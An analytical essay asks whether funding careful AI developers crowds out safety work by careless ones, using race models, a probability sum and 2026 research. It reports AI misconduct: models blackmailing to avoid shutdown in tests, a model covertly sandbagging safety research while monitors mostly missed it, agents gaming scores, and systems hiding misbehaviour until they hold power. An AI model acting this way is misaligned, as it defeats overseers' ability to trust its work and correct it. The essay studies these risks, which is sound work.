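# Does spending by careful AI developers crowd out the safety discoveries that careless developers would have made?

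## The question, the terms and the sum to be worked out

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They differ in how seriously they take the possibility that a future system will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone who worries about that outcome may want to give money to, or work for, whichever developer seems to take the most care, reasoning that somebody is going to build very capable AI and it had better be somebody who is careful about safety. But developers hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers, sell to the same customers and watch what their rivals do, so money given to one can change how safe the others turn out to be.

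One more grant from a funder could pay for forty safety researchers at a careful developer, along with the computers they need. The careful developer would become a little more likely to be the one that builds the decisive system. The grant could also make a careless competitor safer or less safe. The competitor's engineers may copy a method from the new team's papers that their managers would never have paid for, and its customers may start to ask for a safer product after seeing one elsewhere. But a dozen of the forty researchers may have come from that competitor, where they would have worked on much the same problems. Its managers may also cut a month of testing because they face a stronger rival. And if the careful developer's work prevents an embarrassing accident that would have frightened the whole industry, the competitor's managers won't be frightened into taking more care.

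The worry is strongest for people who think careless developers would have found working safety methods anyway while making products that sell. If they are right, the grant may pay for discoveries that would have been made without it, and may even prevent some of them.

Parts of this argument date from 2016, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of a race in which each developer can go faster by taking less care. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and its main consequence, that one developer's cuts to safety encourage its competitors to cut too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied that reasoning to companies. A company that spends less on safety improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everybody else's, which gives the others a reason to spend less as well. A separate discussion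 at about the same time concerned what would happen if nobody intervened. The research group AI Impacts interviewed several fairly optimistic researchers, and *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reported that they were often optimistic because they believed AI would advance gradually and developers would fix problems as they found them.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether helping a careful developer can backfire. In their model, each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance, which wins the race, and safety. They report that a subsidy to a developer much more safety-conscious than its competitor typically makes the world safer than the same subsidy to the competitor would, while a subsidy to one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often lowers safety. In the case they explain most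 fully, safety falls because the developer without the subsidy cuts corners to keep up, and the developer with it may be unable to spend enough on safety to make up the difference. They solved the model by computer at chosen settings, and they describe their claims as robust observations, not theorems. They also describe the view that helping the safety-conscious promotes safety as an existing intuition, so the argument presumably predates their paper. No developer in their model learns from another's discoveries, so the model leaves out a good part of the question.

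### The terms

A careful developer gives up speed or profit to lower the risk of catastrophe. A careless developer does safety work only as far as sales, law or reputation reward it. The word "careless" is slightly unfair, because such a developer may still do a good deal of safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a provider that pursues only profit but still invests in safety, because the firms that build on its system bear costs when the system is unsafe and will pay higher access fees for a safer one. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, companies have less reason to pay for prevention when the harm is diffuse, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source, and many harms from AI fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. A provider can therefore have strong commercial reasons to stop its system from insulting customers,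 but fairly weak ones to study a failure that might happen once, years from now, and affect everyone.

What makes a developer careful is less settled. Jensen and colleagues mainly define safety-consciousness by belief. In their model, the safety-conscious developer thinks safety is expensive to achieve, and its competitor thinks it is cheap. In an appendix they define it instead by how much a disaster would harm the developer, and they find many settings in which a subsidy to the *less* safety-conscious developer does more good. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post whose title uses a common shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, traces caution to the values of a company's leaders, which shield the company from financial pressure. The post counts Anthropic among the more cautious companies and cites its dispute with the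 US Department of Defense as an example of how caution can hurt a company. The source of caution matters to the funder because a developer that is careful because of its beliefs may relax when the evidence changes, whereas one that is careful because of its leaders' values may change when the leaders do.

The default path is the course that AI development takes without extra spending by people worried about catastrophe. The optimists whom AI Impacts interviewed talked in these terms. Rohin Shah, one of the optimists, who summarised the conversations in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated how likely AI was to be safe "without additional intervention by longtermists", people who give great weight to the far future. Many people already work on catastrophic risk, some of them inside the companies, and the default path includes their work because a funder deciding today needs to know what happens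 if it continues and the new grant does not arrive. What would have happened if nobody had ever worried is a different and much more speculative question.

A safety solution is a method that keeps a very capable AI system from causing catastrophe and that a developer can put to use. An invented example shows why both parts of this definition matter. Suppose a careless developer has a 40 percent chance of finding a working method by itself and no chance of getting one from anybody else. Then a careful developer attracts funding and hires some of the people involved, which halves the careless developer's own chance to 20 percent. The careful developer also publishes, which gives the careless developer a separate 40 percent chance of picking up a working method. The careless developer's chance of having at least one method is now 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52 percent, so it is safer even though it is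 less likely to discover a method itself. But if it would use a borrowed method only half the time, the figure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent, and the funding has left it less safe than it was at 40 percent.

A fall in careless developers' own discoveries does not settle the question, because adoption matters as much. The forum post on technical safety research argues that, without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safeguards and reckless ones mostly do not. This is a premise about incentives, which the post supports with reasoning rather than a count of which companies adopted which safeguards.

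Economists call two activities complements if more of one raises the value or amount of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. The terms apply to two different pairs here. The first pair is the safety work of a careful developer and that of a careless one. If they are substitutes, the careless developer does less when the careful one does more. The second pair is safety research and capability research within a single company. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a case in which these two are commercial complements, since few people will buy a car that drives well but not safely. When a product is like this, a company seeking sales will also do safety work. The second pair can be complements even when the first are substitutes, because a company may need safety to sell its product and still be happy to let a rival pay for the research.

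The last assumption concerns who can cause the catastrophe. Under winner-only risk, only the developer that wins the race can cause it, so only the winner's precautions count. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume this in their race model. Under shared risk, any frontier developer can cause it, including one in third place. Gan (2026) assumes this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where a catastrophe that starts at any company destroys what every company stood to gain. Winner-only risk is the natural assumption if one system gets so far ahead that its owner can contain the rest, or if weaker systems cannot do enough damage. Shared risk is closer to the truth if several companies reach dangerous capability within a few months of each other. The choice can reverse a conclusion. For example, Jensen and colleagues' claim that a sufficiently more safety-conscious developer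 is always the better one to subsidise holds under winner-only risk but fails under shared risk.

### Crowding out and risk compensation

A developer that gets some safety without working for it can respond by doing less safety work of its own or by taking more risk. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, distinguishes these responses. Crowding out is the fall in the developer's own safety work. Risk compensation is the developer building a more capable system or deploying it more widely. The term "risk compensation" comes from studies of accidents. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. His argument did not depend on whether they also spent less on brakes, which would have been crowding out.

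Trammell's example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This could happen even if no company dismissed any safety researchers. Trammell then builds a model that excludes crowding out, in which risk compensation alone can cancel or outweigh the benefit of safety work. Trammell does not claim to know whether the effect is large for AI.

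Whether crowding out or risk compensation brings the danger back makes no difference to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a free method would have raised a careless developer's chance of a safe system from 40 to 50 percent. The developer may dismiss part of its safety team and end at 45, or keep the team, launch a more powerful system and also end at 45. The distinction matters for finding evidence and choosing remedies. Crowding out should appear in safety budgets, job postings and publication records. Risk compensation should appear in release dates and in what the released systems can do, so a researcher who checked only the budgets would miss it. A rule that fixes a minimum safety budget addresses crowding out but leaves the developer free to launch something more dangerous.

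### The sum

Let c be the careful share, the fraction of frontier AI effort in careful hands. In the simplest version c is also the chance that a careful developer builds the decisive system. Let p_c be the chance that the system is safe if a careful developer builds it, and p_u the chance that it is safe if a careless developer does. Because the careless developers' chance may itself depend on how much effort is in careful hands, write it p_u(c). Under winner-only risk, the overall chance of a safe outcome is then

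P = c·p_c + (1 − c)·p_u(c).

This is a weighted average. Jensen and colleagues use the same form for their winner-only case, with one term for each developer, equal to the chance that it wins times the chance that its system is safe if it does.

Now let c rise slightly. The part c·p_c grows at the rate p_c. The part (1 − c)·p_u(c) changes for two reasons, because its weight shrinks and because p_u itself may move, and the product rule of calculus gives −p_u + (1 − c)·p_u′(c), where p_u′(c) is the rate at which p_u changes as c rises. Together,

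dP/dc = (p_c − p_u) + (1 − c)·p_u′(c).

The difference p_c − p_u is the direct gain. A slice of the chance of winning passes from developers whose systems are safe with probability p_u to developers whose systems are safe with probability p_c. People who argue for funding the careful developer usually have this part in mind, and it is positive whenever careful developers really are safer. The remainder, (1 − c)·p_u′(c), is the indirect effect: the change in the careless developers' safety, multiplied by the chance that one of them wins anyway. If p_u′(c) is zero, the simple case for the grant is correct as it stands. If it is positive, the case is better than it looked. If it is negative, there is a point at which the two parts cancel:

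p_u′(c) = −(p_c − p_u)/(1 − c).

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Let p_c be 0.8, let p_u be 0.4, and let c start at 0.2. Then P is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is 0.48. If the careful share doubles to 0.4 and p_u stays the same, P rises to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4, which is 0.56. The actual change in P depends on how the careless developers respond.

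| p_u once c has reached 0.4 | P | Change from 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.14 |
| 0.40 (no response) | 0.56 | +0.08 |
| about 0.27 | 0.48 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.04 |

In the break-even row, the fall in p_u exactly cancels the direct gain. That gain is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.08. The loss is the fall in p_u times 0.6, the chance that a careless developer still wins. The grant therefore breaks even when p_u falls by 0.08/0.6, or about 0.13, which is a third of its original value of 0.4. For a very small grant made at c = 0.2, the formula above gives a slope of −0.5, so each percentage point added to the careful share can lower p_u by up to half a point before the grant does net harm.

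A response of a third would be enormous for a single grant. It is harder to dismiss if the careful share of all frontier effort doubles from a fifth to two fifths, because that would move thousands of people and a great deal of computing power from careless developers to careful ones.

The sum holds p_c fixed, although money may also make the careful developer safer. Allowing for that adds c·p_c′(c) to the derivative, a term that matters little while c is small. The sum also treats a developer's share of effort as its chance of winning, but effort spent on safety leaves less for speed. Jensen and colleagues instead set each developer's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance. If performance is proportional to the resources spent on it, a careful developer that is the same size as its only competitor but spends a fifth of its resources on safety wins with probability 0.8/1.8,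 or about 44 percent, rather than 50 percent. The effect of a grant therefore depends on what it pays for. Money for faster chips raises c directly, while money for slow and thorough testing may raise p_c and lower c.

### What can move the careless developers' chance

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a convenient way to sort the influences on p_u. A developer's safety can improve because better technology provides more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or because the developer becomes willing to give up more usefulness. The careful developer's growth can affect either the technology or the willingness.

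The careful developer most obviously affects the technology by drawing inputs away from others. The researchers it hires leave other employers, and the computing power it rents is unavailable to others, at least until suppliers build more. If the researchers who leave careless companies are those who cared most about safety there, p_u may fall by more than in proportion to the number who leave. If the researchers came from universities or from jobs outside AI, the careless companies may lose nothing.

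A careful developer's safety findings can also benefit its rivals. Economists call it a spillover when others benefit from research they did not pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others. A careful developer that does this research anyway may give its rivals something they would not have produced themselves, which is the strongest argument for the grant. A method that any product team would have worked out within the year is worth much less to those rivals.

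A warning sign is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, after which developers or governments take more care. The careful developer may find and publicise such failures, which should raise p_u, or it may prevent them, so that nobody learns from them. Its products may also change what customers expect and what regulators think is feasible, and a careless developer, by definition, responds to both.

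Rivalry mainly affects willingness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A grant that puts the careful developer ahead could put a careless one in that position. Participants in an experiment are not company boards and face no lawsuits or regulators, so the finding is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. But a lead can also grow so large that chasing it becomes pointless. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its competitors can no longer compete in practice and it can turn its resources to safety. Risk compensation also matters, because a careless developer that receives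 a better method may use some of the improvement to move faster.

How much harm these influences can do depends on where p_u starts, because a probability cannot fall below zero. With p_c still at 0.8 and c again rising from 0.2 to 0.4, the grant is a net benefit if the careless developers begin with a chance below 0.2, even if it reduces that chance to zero. If they begin at 0.7, the direct gain is only 0.02, and a fall in their chance to below 0.67 is enough to cancel it. Crowding out should therefore worry optimists about the default path far more than pessimists. In 2019 Shah thought it very likely that AI would turn out safe without extra effort, so on his view a clumsy intervention could do a lot of harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that the default trajectory has a high likelihood of catastrophe, and a funder who accepts that has much less to lose by disturbing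 it.

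## Estimating what careless developers would discover on their own

Crowding out can only prevent discoveries that careless developers would otherwise have made. A funder therefore needs to estimate p_u on the default path before asking how much a grant might lower it.

A careless developer's system could turn out safe because the developer found a safety solution, borrowed one, or didn't need one because ordinary training never produced the dangerous behaviour. Careful spending can crowd out only the discoveries the developer would have gone on to make itself. In the earlier example, p_c is 0.8, p_u starts at 0.4, and the grant raises the careful share from 0.2 to 0.4. The grant does net harm only if p_u falls by more than about 0.13. If the developer's own future discoveries account for 0.1 of the 0.4, losing all of them would lower p_u to 0.3 and leave P at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50,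 still above the original 0.48.

How much an optimist should worry about crowding out depends on why they are optimistic. Someone who thinks today's training methods already suffice should think p_u is high but worry little about crowding out, because careless developers already have those methods. The people who should worry most are those who think that important methods are still missing and that commercial pressure will produce them.

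### What customers notice

Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* lists early problems with AI customer service systems. They give false information about products, explain how to do unsafe or illegal things, refuse to answer reasonable questions, or insult people. Companies respond by training the systems against these failures, which then become rarer. This happens because the company that bought the system hears about the failure within days, knows which product caused it, and can switch to another supplier. Much the same is true of a system that ignores instructions, or a coding system that rewrites a failing test to make it pass, because the buyer finds out when the software breaks.

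How much customers notice depends on how easily they can check the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models work sloppily and oversell their results, and that this is more common, more visible or both on very difficult or hard-to-check tasks. The post also mentions reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did this less than Anthropic's models but was less competent at loosely specified work. A buyer could reasonably choose the more competent product despite the overselling, so customers may notice a problem and still not pay to have it fixed.

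Some failures would produce no complaints, possibly for years, because buyers would be getting what they paid for. Cold Takes describes two such failures with analogies. The cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation, and an AI system that hides its misconduct well would likewise pass its tests. King Lear had to decide how much power to give his daughters based on how they behaved while he still held the throne. An AI system might likewise behave well while people can correct it and badly once they can't, and nobody can run a clean test of the second condition beforehand.

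A careless developer might still remove a hidden problem by accident if it shares a cause and a fix with a visible one. Most of the disagreement about p_u is over how often this happens.

### How much safety the market buys

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published in October 2026, gives the fullest account of commercial demand for safety. It models a market with one language model provider and several competing firms that build on the provider's model, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to somebody who asks about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider pays nothing.

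The provider moves first, by deciding how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over an access fee and decides how much further safety training to do with its own data. Finally the firms compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how much imperfect safety training costs the firm. The firm's own safety data is k, the provider's is n, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

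Each firm adds data until the next data point costs as much as it saves. If λ is the price of a data point and A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, the firm wants a total of

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The firm adds whatever is needed to bring k + n^ρ up to k_m, and nothing if the provider has already reached it. Suppose k_m is 10. When the provider's training is worth 7 to the firm, the firm adds 3. If the provider raises its contribution to 8, the firm cuts its own to 2. This is complete crowding out between two layers of one supply chain, and the system is exactly as safe as before. A subsidy that moved the provider from 7 to 8 would save the firms money without preventing any accidents. Safety improves only when the provider's contribution exceeds 10.

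The provider recovers its spending through the access fee, because bargaining gives it a share of what a safer model saves each firm on accidents or data. One round of training serves every firm, so the provider's return grows with the number of firms, but it doesn't collect the full value. Suppose some extra training would save each of ten firms $100,000 in data collection, and the provider can capture half of the savings. It will collect $500,000, so it won't spend $700,000 on the training, even though the industry would come out $300,000 ahead. The firms would be willing to pay more as a group, but each bargains separately.

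The paper compares these choices with the spending that would maximise the whole industry's profit and the spending that would maximise market welfare, which is industry profit plus the benefit to consumers from what they buy. The provider may spend less than either amount. The downstream firms generally spend more than would maximise industry profit, because part of what a firm gains from a safer product is business taken from its rivals. They also spend more than would maximise market welfare if competition is strong enough that γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2, where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. This takes at least eight firms at γ = 0.5 and at least three at γ = 0.9.

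Adding a competitor can lower total safety in a market with few firms, because competition shrinks each firm's profits and therefore how much it can gain by cutting its accident costs. If the market has many firms, the provider may have enough customers to do all of the safety training itself, and another competitor then raises total safety.

The model is most useful as a guide to p_u for the visible problems. It covers errors such as toxic language and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. Its measure of market welfare does not count the harm accidents do to consumers, so firms that spend more than the benchmark may still spend less than the public would want. The model also includes only one provider, so there is no race between AI developers, and it assumes safety training never makes a system less useful.

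Even so, the formula for k_m gives a rough idea of what happens as a problem becomes harder for customers to see. With β equal to 1, a failure that costs firms a hundredth as much leads to a tenth as much safety data, and one that costs them nothing until the catastrophe leads to none. The formula was not built for such failures, but the incentive it describes is simple enough that the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

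### Will ordinary development find enough?

In October 2023, Tamay Besiroglu objected in *Tamay's Quick takes* to the phrase "doom is the default" because it suggests a future in which developers do little or nothing about safety. Besiroglu thought this improbable because safety has commercial value. Companies make money from automation when people can stop supervising the machine, so alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) lets them sell AI for more tasks. Besiroglu's examples were reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from an AI system's judgements of its answers against written principles. Besiroglu also cited governments' interest in safety and leading companies' spending on it, including the large share of Anthropic's research staff who worked on safety.

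The point about automation seems right and important. The evidence about staff is less useful here because some of those researchers presumably took the job out of worry about catastrophe. They belong to the default path, but their work is weak evidence of what a developer would do for sales alone. In the same thread, the commenter quinn agreed that commerce could take over many parts of alignment, but thought people could reasonably disagree about which parts, and added that developers might make the discoveries in an inconvenient order. The point about order deserved more attention, because a solution that arrives a year after the system that needed it adds nothing to p_u.

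More recent optimists rely less on incentives and more on how training generalises, meaning how far its effects extend to situations unlike those in training. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It points out that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow instructions about programming or in other languages. The likely reason is that a model has already learned the concept of following instructions from its general training text, so a little further training is enough to get the model to apply it.

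The post then proposes a chain in which developers first build a system they can trust with research tasks that would take a person twelve months, then ask it to help build one they can trust with twenty-four-month tasks, and so on. This way, nobody has to align a system vastly more capable than the overseer. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's shortform*, supports a similar chain by observing that judging work is usually easier than doing it, so people should be able to catch and penalise bad behaviour in a system slightly cleverer than themselves. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, expects ordinary engineering to be enough, with developers testing their systems and patching the problems that turn up. Decker also doubts that anyone can align a technology by theorising before it exists, since the people who tried in the 2000s did not anticipate machine learning.

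If these writers are right, careless developers will travel much of the road anyway, because each step also yields a more useful product.

A commenter on the plausibly-fine post replied that training can reward only what the overseer can judge. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned from human ratings to appear to hold a ball, because this was easier than holding it and the raters couldn't tell the difference. Developers can automatically check whether a coding system has rewritten the tests, but they have no comparable check on whether a proposal for aligning the next system will work. The post's author answered that the first trusted system need not do much more work than people can evaluate. That is a fair answer, but the outcome then depends on whether systems will still be honest in their research once people can no longer check it. The author concludes only that the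 arguments are compatible with a probability of AI takeover anywhere between 10 and 90 percent.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues the opposite. It concerns systems that can do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows the steps of such a task in advance, so a developer can specify only the outcome, and the system must be good at pursuing outcomes despite unforeseen obstacles. It will learn new facts and skills as it works, and may end up quite unlike the system that the developer tested. Training rewards outward behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour, so the developer doesn't know which goal the training has produced. The researchers expect catastrophe on the current trajectory even with significant countermeasures,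 which would put p_u close to zero.

The weak step is inferring an unwanted goal from the many goals that fit the same behaviour. Those goals are not necessarily equally likely, and the results on instruction following suggest that training may favour goals that are simple and familiar from human writing. However, the report concerns systems far more capable than those of 2024, so good behaviour in weaker systems is only modest evidence against it. According to the report, some of its sections likely contain mistakes, which could plausibly change its conclusions dramatically.

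Cold Takes gives a narrower reason for doubt. It imagines an argument at an AI company after years of patching. One person points to a chart showing that concerning incidents become rarer as systems become more powerful. The other replies that the systems may simply have become better at not getting caught. No chart could refute this reply. If the count would fall in either case, it should neither reassure nor alarm anyone. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs a test unlike the situations used in training, or a way to look inside the system.

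A more practical view is that the outcome depends on how hard people work on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who believes that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and Jan Leike of Anthropic, who warns that being solvable doesn't mean a problem has been solved. If Greenblatt is right, p_u is probably well below p_c, since careless developers by definition try less. That would increase the direct gain from funding a careful developer.

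### Evidence from 2026

The optimists' case depends on fixes for visible problems also working on hidden ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier fictional tests, models from several companies, including Anthropic, had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training at the time had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not prepare the models to act on their own with software tools. They then trained one model, Claude Sonnet 4, on various sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of trap: opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research, and frame someone for a crime. The amounts of data are in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

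| Added training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar traps, with the model declining to misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar traps, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting step | – | 19% |

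A careless developer embarrassed by headlines about blackmail would probably start with the method in the second row, training on thousands of examples of correct behaviour in nearly the same situation. This helped only a little. The researchers also tried choosing examples with the preference model, which scores answers in ordinary training by predicting what people will prefer. This was the tool closest to commercial practice, and it did even worse. Training on similar traps also failed to reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, even when it improved the score on the traps. A developer that stopped there would have removed the symptom that alerted it to the problem without fixing the problem.

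The advice data gives more support to the optimistic view that careless developers would make these discoveries on their own. It contains no traps for the AI system, and a company might sell help with hard decisions. The model trained on it also did best on a broader audit. In another experiment, adding descriptions of unused software tools and more varied background instructions to the training conversations brought a small but significant improvement. A product team could easily make those changes for other reasons. But most of the benefit from the advice data came from the last step of its preparation, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent. A company selling an ordinary advice service could have produced the weaker version, satisfied its customers and never discovered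 the benefit of the rewriting step.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models from one company, and they do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards. Their results make it plausible that developers would solve some parts of the problem by accident, but they also show how close a developer could come to a good method without finding it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, from the same month, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first read different documents about how they should behave. A developer that copied only the later stage of a successful method might therefore get a different result that its usual tests would not reveal.

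By December the tone at Anthropic was more cautious. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's judgement of its own company's experience, with no experiment or rate to support it, so it deserves less weight than a measurement but more than an outsider's guess. It is consistent with the May results, which showed that the obvious kind of training generalizes poorly, and it suggests that the better kinds had not solved the problem seven months later, at a company working hard on it.

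Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve problems without writing out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning has made accidental discoveries easy, because anyone who reads it may come across a plan to cheat. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will need tools that examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team now builds such tools for use within 6 to 18 months, partly to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers. This is some evidence that practical need can lead developers to uncover hidden problems. It is much less certain that a developer that cared only about sales would pay for the same tools.

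OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a problem that most customers would never encounter. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented as safety research in one version and as capabilities research in the other. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results, and coincided with ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find its exact cause. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for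 many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

Customers who used this model for ordinary programming would have had no reason to complain. OpenAI found the problem because its staff were using the model for safety research and noticed something odd. A developer with few such staff would have had fewer chances to notice. The finding also weakens the hope that each AI system will help align the next. A model that does three eighths less work when the task is safety research would slow the discoveries needed for this, and its users might blame the difficulty of the problem. Careful developers face the same danger, so the finding lowers p_c as well as p_u. It probably lowers p_u by more, because a careless developer is less likely to run the comparison that exposed the problem.

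### From a list of problems to a range for p_u

A single guess at p_u hides these differences, so it is better to build the estimate from a list of the problems that could make a very capable system catastrophic. The forum post *thomasw's shortform* proposes asking of any piece of safety research how likely it is to reduce existential risk and whether outside incentives already reward it enough. The second question can be used to sort the list. A problem counts as commercially visible if paying customers would notice it in ordinary use, trace it to the product and complain before the damage became irreversible. Otherwise it counts as hidden, unless experiments show that the fix for some visible problem also fixes it.

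The next step is to estimate, for each problem, a low and a high probability that a careless developer's system will be free of it in time, whether because the developer solved it, borrowed a solution or never had the problem. Each estimate should assume that the system is already free of the problems higher on the list, because problems often share a cause and a developer that has solved one is more likely to have solved the next. Multiplying the estimates together gives p_u. The numbers below are illustrative guesses.

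| Problem | To customers | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable work and ignored instructions | visible | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Cheating and overselling on work that is hard to check | partly visible | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Misbehaviour only when nobody seems to be watching | hidden | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Misbehaviour only once the system has real power | hidden | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| **p_u** | | **0.06** | **0.64** |

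Someone who thinks instruction following carries over to new situations would choose the high figures for the hidden problems, while someone who gives more weight to Lindsey's remarks and to the poor results of training on similar traps would choose the low ones. Neither choice is unreasonable on the evidence of 2026. Almost all of the difference between 0.06 and 0.64 comes from the bottom three rows.

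The funder should then ask how much of each figure depends on work that the careless developer has yet to do itself. The developer will go on fixing unreliable products whatever its rivals do, because its customers insist. It was doing little about the hidden problems, so there is not much of that work to crowd out. It may still borrow solutions from others, and whether outside research replaces company research is a separate question. Work on the partly visible problems is probably the most likely to be crowded out, because a product team has a reason to do it, but one weak enough that its managers might wait for somebody else.

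If p_c is 0.8 and the careful share rises from 0.2 to 0.4, as before, crowding out cannot turn the grant into a net loss at the low estimate, because that estimate is well below 0.2. At the high estimate, the direct gain is only about 0.03, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.82 in the chance of dealing with cheating and overselling would cancel it.

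## Telling whether safety and capability research are complements or substitutes

Optimists about the default path expect each step towards a more useful AI system to also make it somewhat safer. If they are right, safety research and capability research are complements, and a careless developer will make safety discoveries by trying to build something better. Others think capability research takes time, staff or computing power away from safety. Both groups can be right, because they are often talking about different effects. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and safety work may make products more useful. But the two may also compete for one budget, and a developer that gains some safety may respond by pushing capabilities further.

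Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people rate a model's answers, is arguably an example of all four. Much of the safety research that built on it needed stronger models to work. It probably made chatbots easier to sell. It took up the time of people who could have done other safety research, and it may have encouraged companies to release more capable models.

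### Stronger models as subjects and as researchers

Researchers could test whether stronger models help safety research by giving two similar teams the same safety problem and deadline, but giving one team the newest model and the other a model two years older. If the deadlines differed, the test would mix the benefit of a better model with the drawback of having less time because that model was reached sooner.

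Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two reasons to expect the team with the newer model to do better. First, results from weak systems often fail to carry over to strong ones, so researchers learn more from a system that resembles the one they are worried about. Second, a capable system can do some of the research itself. Paul Christiano, who ran the OpenAI team that developed RLHF for language models, gave an example of the first reason in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had expected some methods more ambitious than RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger.

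There is now fairly strong evidence that AI systems can do safety research on problems that are already well characterized. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores on several safety tests and posted the result for the others, and could repeat this for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

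Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

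These problems all had good tests already, and the tests mattered because agents that worked towards a single test did not produce methods that carried over to other situations. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

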